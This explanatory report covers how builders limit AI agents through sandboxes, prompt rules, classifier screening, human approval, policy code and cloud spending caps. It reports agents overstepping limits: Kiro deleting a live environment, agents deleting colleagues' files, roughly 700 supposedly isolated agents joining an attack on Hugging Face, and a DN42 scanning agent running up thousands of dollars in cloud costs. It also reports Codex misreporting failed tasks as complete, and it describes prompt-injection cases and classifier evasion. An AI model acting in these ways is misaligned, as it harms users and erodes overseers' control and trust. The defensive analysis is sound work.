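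Even an incomplete hard limit is better than the same limit written in a prompt. Lee and Lee cite an experiment that compared ways of limiting which tools an agent uses. With only general instructions in the prompt, the rate of unauthorized tool calls ranged from 48.5% to 68.5%. Listing the permitted tools in the prompt reduced it to between 4% and 37%. When a proxy hid all other tools from the agent, the rate was zero.

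### Flaws in the boundary, and what it hides

A sandbox can't protect against code that runs before the sandbox starts. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported several weaknesses in Claude Code, three of which let a project's files run code before the user had agreed to trust the project. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded someone else's project to review it. As Claude Code started up, it read the project's settings, ran a hook it found there, and only then asked whether the developer trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed all three weaknesses by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading such files.

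In Anthropic's experience, the standard components have been dependable, but its own additions have failed. Attackers have tested common virtual machine and container software for years, while the allowlist proxy that let the Cowork files out was new. Anthropic therefore advises builders to be wary of custom parts. Two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms run outside the virtual machine's operating system, so they would still work if the agent took complete control inside it.

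Isolation can still fail on a large scale. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI evaluation found a way to communicate, although they were "meant to be fully isolated from one another". About 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI responded with more isolated sandboxes and tighter internet access, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

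Customers usually have little way to tell in advance whether a boundary will hold. Willison (2026) complains that sandbox makers rarely document their products thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust a sandbox. He praises Anthropic's account of its designs as an exception.

Isolation has another drawback, which companies discovered when they evaluated Cowork. Many of them run security software on employees' computers to detect suspicious behavior. The virtual machine that confines Claude also prevents this software from monitoring what happens inside it. The software can detect only that the virtual machine is running.

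A company that adopts the stronger boundary loses some of its ability to notice when something gets past it. Anthropic lets administrators collect logs of Cowork's activity, but only after the fact, and acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. The logs may also show nothing wrong. If malicious instructions in a document cause an agent to send data through a permitted service, the log records a successful, authorized request.

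### The Kiro outage and inherited permissions

Sometimes the agent doesn't have to get past any boundary, because it has the full permissions of the person who started it. This may be what happened at Amazon in December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the Financial Times's February 2026 report on the case. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers at Amazon's cloud business had allowed the company's coding agent, Kiro, to make certain changes. Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on, which caused a 13-hour interruption to a system that customers used.

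The newspaper also reported that Amazon treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers operating them and gave the tools the same permissions. Such changes normally required a second person's approval, but the engineers involved didn't need it. Amazon employees described a second outage involving a different AI tool.

Amazon disputes much of this. It attributes the December interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI," and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It says the event was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions. No customers contacted Amazon about it. Amazon calls the report of a second event affecting its cloud business entirely false. It also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected"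 and that Kiro by default asks for authorization before acting.

The two accounts disagree about whom to blame, but they agree that Kiro had enough access to cause the outage. The newspaper says the agent made a bad decision while using an engineer's permissions, while Amazon says those permissions were too broad to begin with and Kiro inherited them. In either case, a separate login that couldn't delete a live system would have prevented the outage.

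Amazon is right that any tool with the same permissions could have caused the outage, but an engineer working by hand might not have chosen to delete the environment. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but an inherited login can be dangerous even if they aren't. An agent that inherits an engineer's login for a routine repair can immediately use broad permissions that the engineer may hold for a rare emergency and know not to use on an ordinary day.

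After the outage, Amazon added safeguards, including staff training and a requirement that a colleague review access to live systems. A reviewer can catch a bad plan or an unnecessary permission, but an agent that passes review with an engineer's full login can still damage anything the engineer could.

Blast radius came up again in March 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported on a later group of incidents at Amazon. The company said only one involved AI, and that the cause was an engineering team's error, which its systems had allowed "to have broader impact than it should have." Internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times had originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor. According to CNBC, that reference was gone by the time staff met to discuss the incidents.

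Giving every agent its own login would make its permissions easier to limit, but Anthropic considers it an open question whether agents should have their own identities or act as extensions of their users. It suspects the answer is some of both. Cowork already works roughly this way. The user's credentials stay on the user's computer, outside the virtual machine, and each session gets a token with narrower permissions. If something goes wrong, the user can cancel that token and keep working.

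## Instructions, classifiers, approvals and policy code

A sandbox can keep an agent away from files and accounts it doesn't need, but the agent's owner still has to trust it with the ones it does need. Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer complaints and pay refunds. The agent can't pay refunds without access to the refund system, so the shop has to limit which refunds it pays. Roughly from the softest limit to the hardest, the shop could write instructions for the agent, have a second model screen its actions, ask an employee to approve each refund, or write code that checks every payment.

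### Written instructions

The shop could add a sentence to the agent's prompt: "Refund no more than $100, and only to the card the customer paid with." Coding agents often read such rules from a file in the project folder, which for Claude Code is CLAUDE.md. The model reads the rules along with the customer's messages and the rest of its input, then picks an action. Nothing else checks whether the action follows the rules. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) calls this "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave," because an attacker who misleads the model also disables the only thing enforcing the rule.

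That judgment is too harsh for an agent that nobody is attacking. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code) 128 maintenance jobs each, such as deleting old files and canceling tasks on shared computers. The agents proposed 143 actions outside the jobs' intended scope, such as deleting a colleague's files. When the researchers added a sentence to each request stating what the agent could change and reran all 384 jobs, the agents proposed no such actions.

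Results were worse in an experiment that Lee and Lee cite, where agents called unlisted tools even though their prompt listed the permitted ones. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents under one rules file, and none obeyed an instruction planted in the material they read. But an agent's own report is weak evidence that it did what it was told. In 11 of 36 steps, Codex reported the task complete when it had failed most of the hidden tests.

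The refund agent also has to read messages from strangers, and one of them might write that the shop's policy has changed and refunds now go to a different account. Training helps models resist this kind of prompt injection. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt. When the attacker had 100 attempts and adapted to what had failed, the success rate was 5% to 6%.

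The second number matters more to the shop because the attacker decides how many times to try. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 9.5%. The measured figure is lower, perhaps because an attack that fails once tends to keep failing, although 0.1% is also a rounded number. An attacker can also target many agents. If 1,000 agents read the same poisoned web page and each has a 0.1% chance of following its instructions, one will follow them on average.

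Newer models seem somewhat more resistant. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a July 2026 evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from the testing company Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 attacks ten times each. Without additional safeguards, the attacks succeeded an average of 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models and 19% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But the testers had optimized the attacks against Opus 4.7, so no model in the comparison faced attacks adapted to it. The evaluation doesn't show how the newer models would perform after 100 adaptive attempts.

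### Model-based classifiers

The shop could add a classifier, a second model that screens actions before they take effect. Claude Code's auto mode works this way. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier doesn't check actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, or edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo. It checks nearly everything else, including shell commands and web requests.

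The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions. Anthropic removes Claude's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes tool outputs, because injected text arrives through them. The classifier's instructions contain more than twenty rules about what to block, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk or turning off logging, and a few exceptions. They also require the classifier to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise.

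It decides in two stages. The first stage gives a one-word answer, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If that answer is to block, the second stage considers the same information again and reasons before deciding. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%.

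The second stage also lets more harmful actions through. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude had been overeager, meaning it tried to help but went beyond what the user had allowed. The first stage missed 6.6% of these and the full system missed 17%. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be 10% or 30%. The sample also includes only actions that somebody noticed.

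At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, the system will block about two harmless actions when an agent takes 500. A single block doesn't end the session. Claude receives the reason and usually finds another way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the system hands the decision to a person, or stops if nobody is there.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let Claude overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

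A classifier can also approve a command that does exactly what the user asked but still causes damage. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who told Claude Code to run a deployment tool, which then replaced a source file with a comment. In another case, a database update also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed both. The paper proposes running the command in a sandbox first and giving the approver a short report of what changed. In both cases, the report was enough to justify blocking the command. This works well for files, but the shop can't easily test a bank transfer in a sandbox.

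After the safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, Anthropic gave it more information about the user's code and where data was going, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In the Trajectory Labs evaluation, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with auto mode on. 5.8% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's equivalent, although OpenAI released a new version of it shortly before Anthropic published the results.

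### Human approval

An approval system pauses the agent and shows a person the proposed action. The person may know things that are missing from the agent's input, such as a refund that a manager promised over the phone. Wang and colleagues argue that people are indispensable because no model, however capable, can work out a fact that nobody gave it.

They surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that all of them involved people in some way, 15 by asking for approval while the agent worked. They also report that none used a model to check actions against the user's intent. This is hard to reconcile with auto mode, which Anthropic had described the month before. By November, Codex and Qwen Code had similar features. The argument about missing facts doesn't depend on what companies sell, though.

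Approval fatigue weakens human approval, because people who see many requests stop reading them. The share of permission prompts that Claude Code users accepted rose from about 93% to 97% by August 2026. A more telling sign is that they rejected only 3% of individual commands but 39% of Claude's plans, which they see less often and have more reason to read.

Anthropic also tested attention to permission prompts directly. Through a research company, it hired 1,053 professional testers who knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior it was measuring. At one point in each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other prompts.

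Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. It allowed only 6 that a tester refused, so adding the testers' judgment to the classifier's would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. However, the testers weren't working on their own projects and might have been more careful with code they cared about. Anthropic also published these numbers while making the case for a product change.

Its evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

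Many people turn off approval prompts for some or all actions, so the prompts protect fewer people than their design suggests. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that automatically approved some shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

However, approving more requests may be a sign of skill. Anthropic found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt Claude more often. They seem to watch the work as a whole and step in when something goes wrong, which may be a better use of attention than judging every command separately.

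This kind of supervision requires someone to watch the agent and understand what it is doing. Anthropic expects this to get harder as agents write more complicated commands and work in groups. Interrupting also comes too late for some actions. A developer can stop Claude halfway through a bad rewrite and restore the old code, but a shop employee who notices a bad refund after the agent has sent it may not get the money back.

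A shop employee who has to approve 200 of an AI agent's refunds a day will probably stop reading them. If the agent needs approval only for the five largest, the employee has time to look up each of those orders. The shop then needs another way to limit the refunds the agent pays on its own.

### Policy code

When an agent uses a tool, it sends the tool's name and some arguments, such as an amount and a recipient. Because these have a fixed format, ordinary code can check them. In the notation of Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, the shop's rule might be:

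`allow issue_refund when amount <= 100 and pay_to == "original card"`

The code compares each proposed refund with the rule, then either allows it or returns an error explaining the refusal so that the agent can try something else. This is a hard limit, so even if a customer persuades the agent to send $80 to a new account, the code blocks the payment.

The rule still permits some harmful refunds. A customer whose $500 order arrived in perfect condition could persuade the agent to pay five refunds of $100, because each one satisfies the rule. It also blocks useful refunds, such as $140 for a coffee machine that arrived broken. The shop could stop the repeated refunds by limiting the total refunded on each order. But the decision to refund the coffee machine should depend on whether it was broken, and code that checks only amounts and cards can't determine that.

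A general-purpose assistant needs different rules for every task, and few users would write them by hand. Progent has a model write them. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to do whatever Alice's email about this week's to-do list says:

1. A model reads the user's request and writes a policy that permits only a search for that email.
2. The agent finds the email, which asks for a summary of the user's recent emails, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes permitting three more tools, to read emails, look up the Slack account and post messages.
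3. A solver, which is a program that can prove whether one set of rules permits anything another set doesn't, finds that the new policy is broader. The change therefore needs approval.
4. The agent learns that the user's Slack name is "alice," and the model proposes restricting messages to that name. This only removes permissions, so it takes effect automatically.
5. One of the recent emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. If this fools the model into proposing permission to send email, the solver detects another expansion, and the approver can refuse it. The code then blocks the agent's attempt to send the inbox, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

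The model can make mistakes in writing the rules, but it can't loosen them without approval. Only 6% of the updates in Shi and colleagues' tests loosened the rules, so a person would see far fewer requests than if every action needed approval. The approver still has to tell Alice's legitimate request from the attacker's, and both arrive by email.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, separates planning from reading. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with an agent that must find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him a message. One model receives the user's request but never the contents of the channel. It writes the whole plan as a short program to read the channel, extract Bob's address and send the message. A second model reads the channel and extracts the address, but it has no tools and can't change the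 plan.

An interpreter (a program that runs the plan line by line) makes the actual tool calls. It labels every piece of data with where it came from and who may read it. If someone has posted a message in the channel that passes off their own address as Bob's, the second model may well return the wrong address. But it can't make the interpreter forward the user's files, because the plan has no step that does so. Before sending the message, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. If the policy requires the recipient's address to come from a trusted source, this check would block an address taken from a public channel.

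That policy would also block Bob's real address if it came from the same channel, because the label records only where the address came from, not whether it is correct. The policy improves on a network allowlist by checking where data came from. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a sandbox that permits outgoing email can't stop an agent from sending secrets in a plausible message.

### What the checks cost in finished work

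Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, Slack, travel and office software. It contains 97 ordinary tasks and 629 cases in which someone has planted text in the data to hijack the agent. Shi and colleagues report that Progent cut successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though their test automatically approved every expansion. The agent completed about as many tasks as before. The first policy, written before the agent had read anything untrusted, cut successful attacks to 2.5% without any updates, so automatic approval may be less risky than it sounds. When a person reviewed each expansion, no attacks succeeded, but Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness.

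Rival researchers have had less success with the same tools. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, and *SecureClaw* (2026) both reran Progent and CaMeL on AgentDojo to compare them with their own systems:

| Test | Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when not under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hempel and colleagues | None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| | Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% |
| | CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% |
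| | KAIROS | 2.7% | 85.1% |
| *SecureClaw* | Progent | 3.8% | 60.8% |
| | CaMeL | 0% | 29.9% |
| | SecureClaw | 0.6% | 60.8% |

CaMeL stopped almost every attack in both tests but finished fewer than two-fifths of the tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), by contrast, describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent. The table may understate CaMeL's task performance, because *SecureClaw* had to adapt both programs to the benchmark and competitors have little reason to tune a rival's system.

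Progent's results vary with who writes the policies and which attacks are tested. No attacks succeeded against Progent in *Bounded Agents* (2026), which used hand-written policies. Shi and colleagues left out two attacks that persuade the agent to recommend a particular hotel. Both hotels are legitimate choices, so a rule about permitted actions can't stop this manipulation. The two rival tests used all 629 cases, which may explain part of the difference in results.

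AgentDojo may also make these defenses look more practical than they are. *AgentDyn* (2026) contains open-ended tasks in which the agent has to discover what to do along the way. Hempel and colleagues report that an agent using Progent completed 6.7% of these tasks, compared with 53.3% for an undefended agent. They left out CaMeL because it fixes its plan before the task begins. A refund agent also has to change course partway through a task when a customer's third message reveals that the problem was a double charge.

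KAIROS loses less work because it can postpone a decision. Suppose an online setup guide tells a coding agent to install a small program that runs every time the agent saves its work. The program could be legitimate or malicious. KAIROS holds the change and lets the agent continue on a private copy. If the program then tries to send out the user's keys, the policy blocks the transmission, and a judge model that reviews the held changes discards the program. Schneider's monitor had to allow or stop each step as it came, before such evidence could appear.

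The delay is possible only when the agent can continue without a real answer from outside. Delaying also makes the judge important. When Hempel and colleagues had KAIROS refuse every uncertain action instead of consulting a judge, it completed only 42.7% of AgentDojo's tasks. The judge recovered the tasks lost to refusals without measurably raising the success rate of ordinary attacks. But the judge is a model, so attackers can try to manipulate it. On a version of the benchmark that rewrites each attack over six rounds, 8.8% of attacks succeeded against KAIROS. These exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document's instructions.

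Nikolaou and colleagues add a check to CaMeL that examines the plan before any tool runs, so it can enforce a requirement such as "close or escalate every security incident before finishing." If a plan omits that step, the check can reject it and request a new one, whereas a monitor that can only stop an agent can't make it close an incident. The plan could still fail when the agent runs it, for example if the ticketing system is down.

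Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, apply fixed rules to the path information takes between agents, tools and databases. They report that no attacks succeeded in their tests and that the agent completed about as many tasks as an unprotected one. Their design assumes that the tools are trustworthy.

### The specification problem

Hard enforcement doesn't help with harm that the rule's author failed to foresee. A list of forbidden actions lets through anything missing from it. An allowlist blocks unlisted actions, but its author can still fail to foresee how someone might misuse a permitted one. The shop's rule, an allowlist, permitted five refunds on one order.

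Classifiers have the same problem when the user hasn't stated a limit. In one of Yang and colleagues' jobs, the user asked an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of project tickets. The agent was supposed to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention ownership. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the automatic checker approved. Across all such jobs, the checkers approved 54% of out-of-bounds actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. These rates are much higher than auto mode's 17% because 132 of the 143 actions broke a rule that wasn't in the request or in anything the tools had returned.

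It is debatable whether a checker is wrong to approve an action that nobody prohibited. A user who asks for old files to be deleted, without naming exceptions, has arguably authorized deleting all of them. If some of the files belong to a colleague, the colleague loses them whether or not the approval was a mistake.

A stronger model didn't solve the problem. After the researchers gave Codex's checker a more capable model, it approved 82 of 84 out-of-bounds actions, up from 77. Claude Code's checker appeared to improve with Claude Opus 5.5, but only because that model refused to answer at the second stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

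Stating the missing rule worked much better. Adding one sentence about what the agent was allowed to change cut the checkers' miss rates on the same recorded actions from 67–92% to 8–26%. The checkers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. But the researchers wrote those sentences from the benchmark's answer key. A real user would have to realize in advance that a colleague's files were in the same place.

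Once the rule was explicit, giving the checker more information about the target also reduced misses. In a separate test that pooled several models, the miss rate was 9% with the rule alone, 2% when the checker also received the tools' output, and 1% when it received details such as each file's owner as well. Without the rule, the same information made no overall difference. This is a problem for auto mode, because Anthropic withholds tool output from the classifier to protect it from injected text. Code that looked up each file's owner and passed on only that fact might avoid most of the injection risk.

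Having a model write the rules still leaves gaps. Wang and colleagues cite AgentSpec, a system whose automatically written rules covered only about 71% of the constraints needed.

Users can avoid some of this by delegating more narrowly. In Yang and colleagues' tests, at most 3% of requests that specified exactly what to change led an agent to propose something out of bounds. For requests that gave only a range of tickets and didn't include the word "my," the figure was 31% for Claude Code and Qwen Code and 75% for Codex. A shop's agent has much less to guess when told to refund a particular order than when asked to sort out the week's complaints.

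## Cloud spending and the delay in counting it

People who write rules for an AI agent can forget to limit its spending. In May 2026, an agent ran up a cloud bill of $6,531.30 within about a day. The agent cited an instruction that kept it from writing code in repositories, the shared folders where programmers track changes to files, but nothing limited what it could spend.

### The DN42 scan

DN42 is a network that hobbyists run to practice the work of an internet provider, using the same routing systems as the real internet. Lan Tian recounts in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026) that an account called JertLinc3522 posted a request on the network's code-hosting site on May 9. The account introduced itself as a friendly AI agent whose user wanted it to join the network and index it. Because of its instruction about code, the agent asked an administrator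 to write the registration files. It also mentioned a deadline the following week, when its AWS key would expire.

The volunteers closed the request and pointed the agent to the registration guide. When it replied that it couldn't write code without explicit permission, they told it to ask its owner. It did, and the owner agreed, according to *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), a blog post drafted with AI assistance. Later that day the agent submitted a proposal to scan DN42's entire address range every hour, at 100 gigabits a second.

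To do this, the agent rented five large machines, each with 48 virtual processors, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*. It added load balancers, which spread traffic among machines, and small programs that AWS runs on demand. The agent described the whole setup in a template, a file from which AWS builds everything listed, then applied the template repeatedly, which created duplicates.

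No amount of money would have made the plan work, because the range contains about 2^120 addresses. One DN42 member estimated that checking a single block of 2^64 addresses at that speed would take about a thousand years, and the range contains 72 quadrillion such blocks. The scan would also have overwhelmed the members' own servers, many of which have connections a hundred to a thousand times slower. InfoQ cites community estimates that a server costing $5 a month could have done the job, presumably by checking only addresses in use.

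The agent urged the volunteers to hurry because its machines were "already provisioned and standing by, consuming credits with each passing hour." Members of the network's chat channel then quietly agreed to waste its money. They had it calculate how long the scan would take and follow an absurd opt-out procedure, which led to a website listing each member's "happiness level." They also sent it to a page of generated nonsense, which it recognized as nonsense. Their efforts may have added to the bill, and a forecast of the task's cost would not have included that amount.

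The operator noticed the charges on a credit card and stopped the agent after about 24 hours. On May 10, someone claiming to be the operator emailed DN42's mailing list to ask for donations toward the $6,531.30 bill, and the members refused. The operator later said AWS had reduced the bill to $1,894. Both figures come from the person asking for donations, and one member had suspected a scam from the first message. The agent's messages are better documented because Lan Tian reproduces them.

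The instruction about code was a soft limit that the agent followed until the operator lifted it, but it did not apply to the machines. The agent's key had nearly unrestricted access, much like the login that Amazon's Kiro used before its outage. The key's expiry date was the only hard limit in the case that could have ended the spending. At $6,531 a day, an agent whose key lasts another week can spend about $45,700. InfoQ recommends short-lived credentials for agents, but a week is not short for an agent that can rent machines in seconds.

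### A bill from stolen keys

Spending limits also matter when the agent has done nothing wrong. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month and was then charged $14,000 for a single day. The agency had tried a chatbot on Bedrock, AWS's service for renting AI models, with access keys stored on one of its rented machines. Attackers extracted the keys and used them to run Anthropic's Claude models.

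Tobias Schmidt, the AWS consultant who reported the incident, blames two defaults for the size of the bill. The keys gave full access to Bedrock, and in 2025 AWS had removed the switch that customers used to enable individual models, so every model was available. The agency had designed its chatbot to use only Haiku, a small, cheap Claude model, and expected to pay less than $100.

No instruction to the chatbot could have prevented this theft, because the attackers bypassed the chatbot. A ban on large machines wouldn't have helped either, because they didn't rent any. To profit from a stolen cloud key by mining cryptocurrency, a thief has to rent machines, avoid detection and turn the output into money over several days, whereas a thief can sell access to an AI model directly to a buyer. If the agency had restricted the keys to Haiku, the attackers could still have used them, but each request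 would have cost much less.

### Why an alert is not a cap

According to InfoQ, the victims in both cases learned about the spending from their credit cards rather than from AWS. AWS's cost reports can lag up to 24 hours behind actual use. AWS Budgets, its tool for tracking spending against a target, uses the same delayed data. It can send a warning or automatically apply a policy that blocks further use, but the money may be spent by then. The DN42 agent ran for only about a day, so an automatic action on a $50 budget might have taken effect after the operator had stopped the agent.

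A warning also has no effect until someone reads it and acts. Advice on the subject often fails to distinguish clearly between warnings and hard caps. *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* includes AWS Budgets among its suggestions for a hard dollar cap, but a comment in its sample command explains that the alarm doesn't stop the agent.

Amazon itself spent $1.8 million using Claude Sonnet to match information about authors with product listings, in a project that failed. Constantin's *Amazon's $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI's runaway costs* (2026) reports that the project went 860% over budget, which implies an original budget of roughly $190,000. Nobody noticed the overrun for five months, according to TechSpot's *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project* (2026). Instant cost data would have made the figures available only about a day sooner, so it would have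 done little to shorten that delay.

On July 16, 2026, a faulty change corrupted the data AWS uses to convert usage into charges, and customers began seeing estimated bills in the trillions of dollars. *AWS's own alarms saw the problem coming, and still didn't stop it* (Heaton, 2026), which draws on AWS's status update, reports that the alarms detected the fault within eight minutes but neither stopped the calculation nor notified the engineers. AWS started investigating about four and a half hours later, after customers complained, and the wrong estimates kept appearing for nearly 34 hours.

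AWS reports a machine launch much sooner than its cost. CloudTrail, AWS's log of account activity, records a request to launch a machine or run a model within minutes. InfoQ therefore recommends setting alerts on those records. With such alerts, the DN42 operator could have learned of the first large machine almost immediately. Someone would still have had to be awake to respond, unless the operator had written code to shut the machine down. The log also doesn't record cost, so a launch looks the same whether the machine will run for an hour or a month.

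### Google's caps

In 2026, Google and AWS began offering caps that cut off usage automatically. Google started with AI Studio, its site for developers who use Gemini models. *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026) announced monthly caps for individual projects in March. Google enforces these caps after a delay of about ten minutes, and customers must pay for anything spent in that time. The thieves in the Bedrock case spent an average of $9.72 a minute, so at that rate a ten-minute delay would cost about $97.

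Google also sets a maximum for the whole billing account, which is useful if an agent can create new projects. But Google raises this maximum automatically as the customer's usage and payment history grow, so an agent that spends heavily every month helps raise its own spending limit if the bills are paid on time.

At least one customer has reported a much larger overrun than a ten-minute delay would suggest. In *~500$ in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, David wrote that a project with a €600 monthly limit reached €1,006.55 on May 30–31, 2026. The project would have had to spend about €41 a minute to exceed its limit by €406.55 in ten minutes. Someone with a stolen key might spend that fast, but it seems at least as likely that the cap took more than ten minutes to take effect. This single report is weak evidence of how often the caps fail.

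Google extended spend caps to its wider cloud business as a public preview on July 28. *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026) promises that caps on AI services trigger "within minutes." Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* explains that actual costs can take more than a day to appear, so for services whose costs it can estimate quickly, Google uses list prices and ignores discounts and credits. A customer with a 20% discount and a $500 cap would be cut off after spending about $400.

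Each cap covers one service in one project for one calendar month. Once estimated spending passes the cap, Google blocks new requests but lets running ones finish. The customer pays for those requests and for any earlier usage Google hadn't yet counted. Google advises customers to set the cap slightly below the most they can afford, but a slight margin won't cover the overspending of an agent that spends quickly.

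The preview covered only four services: the Gemini API, Google's platform for building agents, and two services that run customers' code. It didn't cover ordinary virtual machines, so these caps wouldn't have stopped the DN42 agent if it had rented its machines from Google. Google said later releases would add more services.

The caps can also lapse. Google lifts them on the first day of each month, so an agent stuck in a loop on May 31 can resume on June 1. If someone lifts a cap by hand, it won't trigger again that month unless they also raise the amount. Moving the project to another billing account removes the cap. An agent's login shouldn't include permission to lift or raise a cap or to move the project, for the same reason that the programs Saltzer and Schroeder described couldn't change their own memory bounds.

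### AWS's spend limits

AWS's version covers more. A customer sets a monthly pre-tax spending limit for a project, and AWS pauses the project and stops all its resources when spending reaches the limit. This would have applied to everything the DN42 agent rented. But in August 2026, AWS was still releasing the feature to a limited number of customers, and its documentation carried the same warning on September 1. AWS describes the limit as the most a customer will pay but doesn't state how quickly the pause takes effect.

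The lowest limit AWS accepts is $20 or a conservative estimate of the project's likely spending, whichever is greater. The estimate takes into account this month's costs, the resources now running and the previous month's activity. AWS requires this minimum so that normal variation doesn't shut a project down. As a result, a customer who discovers a runaway agent can't impose a low limit without first stopping the machines the agent has started.

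AWS offers three optional controls that act before the project reaches its limit. AWS can stop new resources from launching about seven days before the date it expects the project to reach the limit, pause idle resources about five days before, and pause the most expensive resources about four days before.

These controls suit spending that rises gradually, but they can't give a week's warning when an agent uses up a month's limit in an afternoon. The test for idle machines covers the previous 14 days, so it would probably miss machines that an agent launched this morning and left idle, as the DN42 agent did.

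### When the cap does the damage

Some charges stop only when the provider deletes something. A company that runs its own customized model on Bedrock may reserve computing capacity for it, and AWS cannot pause that reservation. If the company has turned on the control for its most expensive resources, AWS may delete the reservation and the custom model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned. The training data survives, but the company has to train the model again. A company trying to avoid a $500 overrun could lose a model that cost far more to make.

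AWS is more careful with rented machines. It copies a machine's attached disks before terminating the machine, so the researcher's 200 recordings would survive on disk, but any transcript held only in memory would be lost. AWS also keeps a project's data when spending first reaches the limit, but permanently deletes it if the customer does nothing for 90 days after the pause. A researcher who stored the only copy of the recordings there, hit the limit in June and then left for four months of fieldwork would lose them because of the spending cap, which is the kind of loss a sandbox is supposed to prevent.

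Google deletes nothing when a cap triggers, but storage and other permanent resources keep running and incurring charges. Both companies face the same problem and have handled it differently. Storing data costs money every month, so once a customer reaches a true cap on total spending, either the provider pays for the storage or the data must eventually be deleted.

A pause can be expensive even if all the data survives, because an online shop that reaches its limit may go offline. The control on new launches can cause trouble earlier by preventing a shop from adding machines when traffic rises. AWS designed spend limits for experiments and learning, and suggests them for live services only if a brief pause is acceptable. The DN42 members who set out to waste the agent's money could have used the same tactics to shut down a service that had a cap.

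A wrong number may also trigger a cap. During the July billing error, one customer with charges of $0.19 received an estimate of $2.5 billion (Dina, 2026, *An AWS billing bug sent users estimated charges*). Amazon said the estimates "do not reflect actual usage and charges" (Shanklin, 2026, *A bug in AWS has caused some customers' bills to spike*). Any automatic cap that relied on those estimates would have shut down that customer's project.

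### Comparing limits on the DN42 bill

The DN42 agent spent an average of about $272 an hour, or $4.54 a minute. If its operator had been willing to lose $50, the agent would have spent that in 11 minutes.

| Limit | What it would have done | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| $50 prepaid balance, with the provider covering any overrun | Stopped the machines once the provider noticed that the balance was gone | $50 |
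| $50 cap with a ten-minute delay, with the customer paying the overrun | Stopped the machines about 21 minutes after spending began | $95 |
| $50 cap based on day-old cost data | Taken effect at about the time the operator stopped the agent anyway | Up to $6,531 |
| Ban on large machines | Refused all five machines before they started | Depends on what the agent did next |

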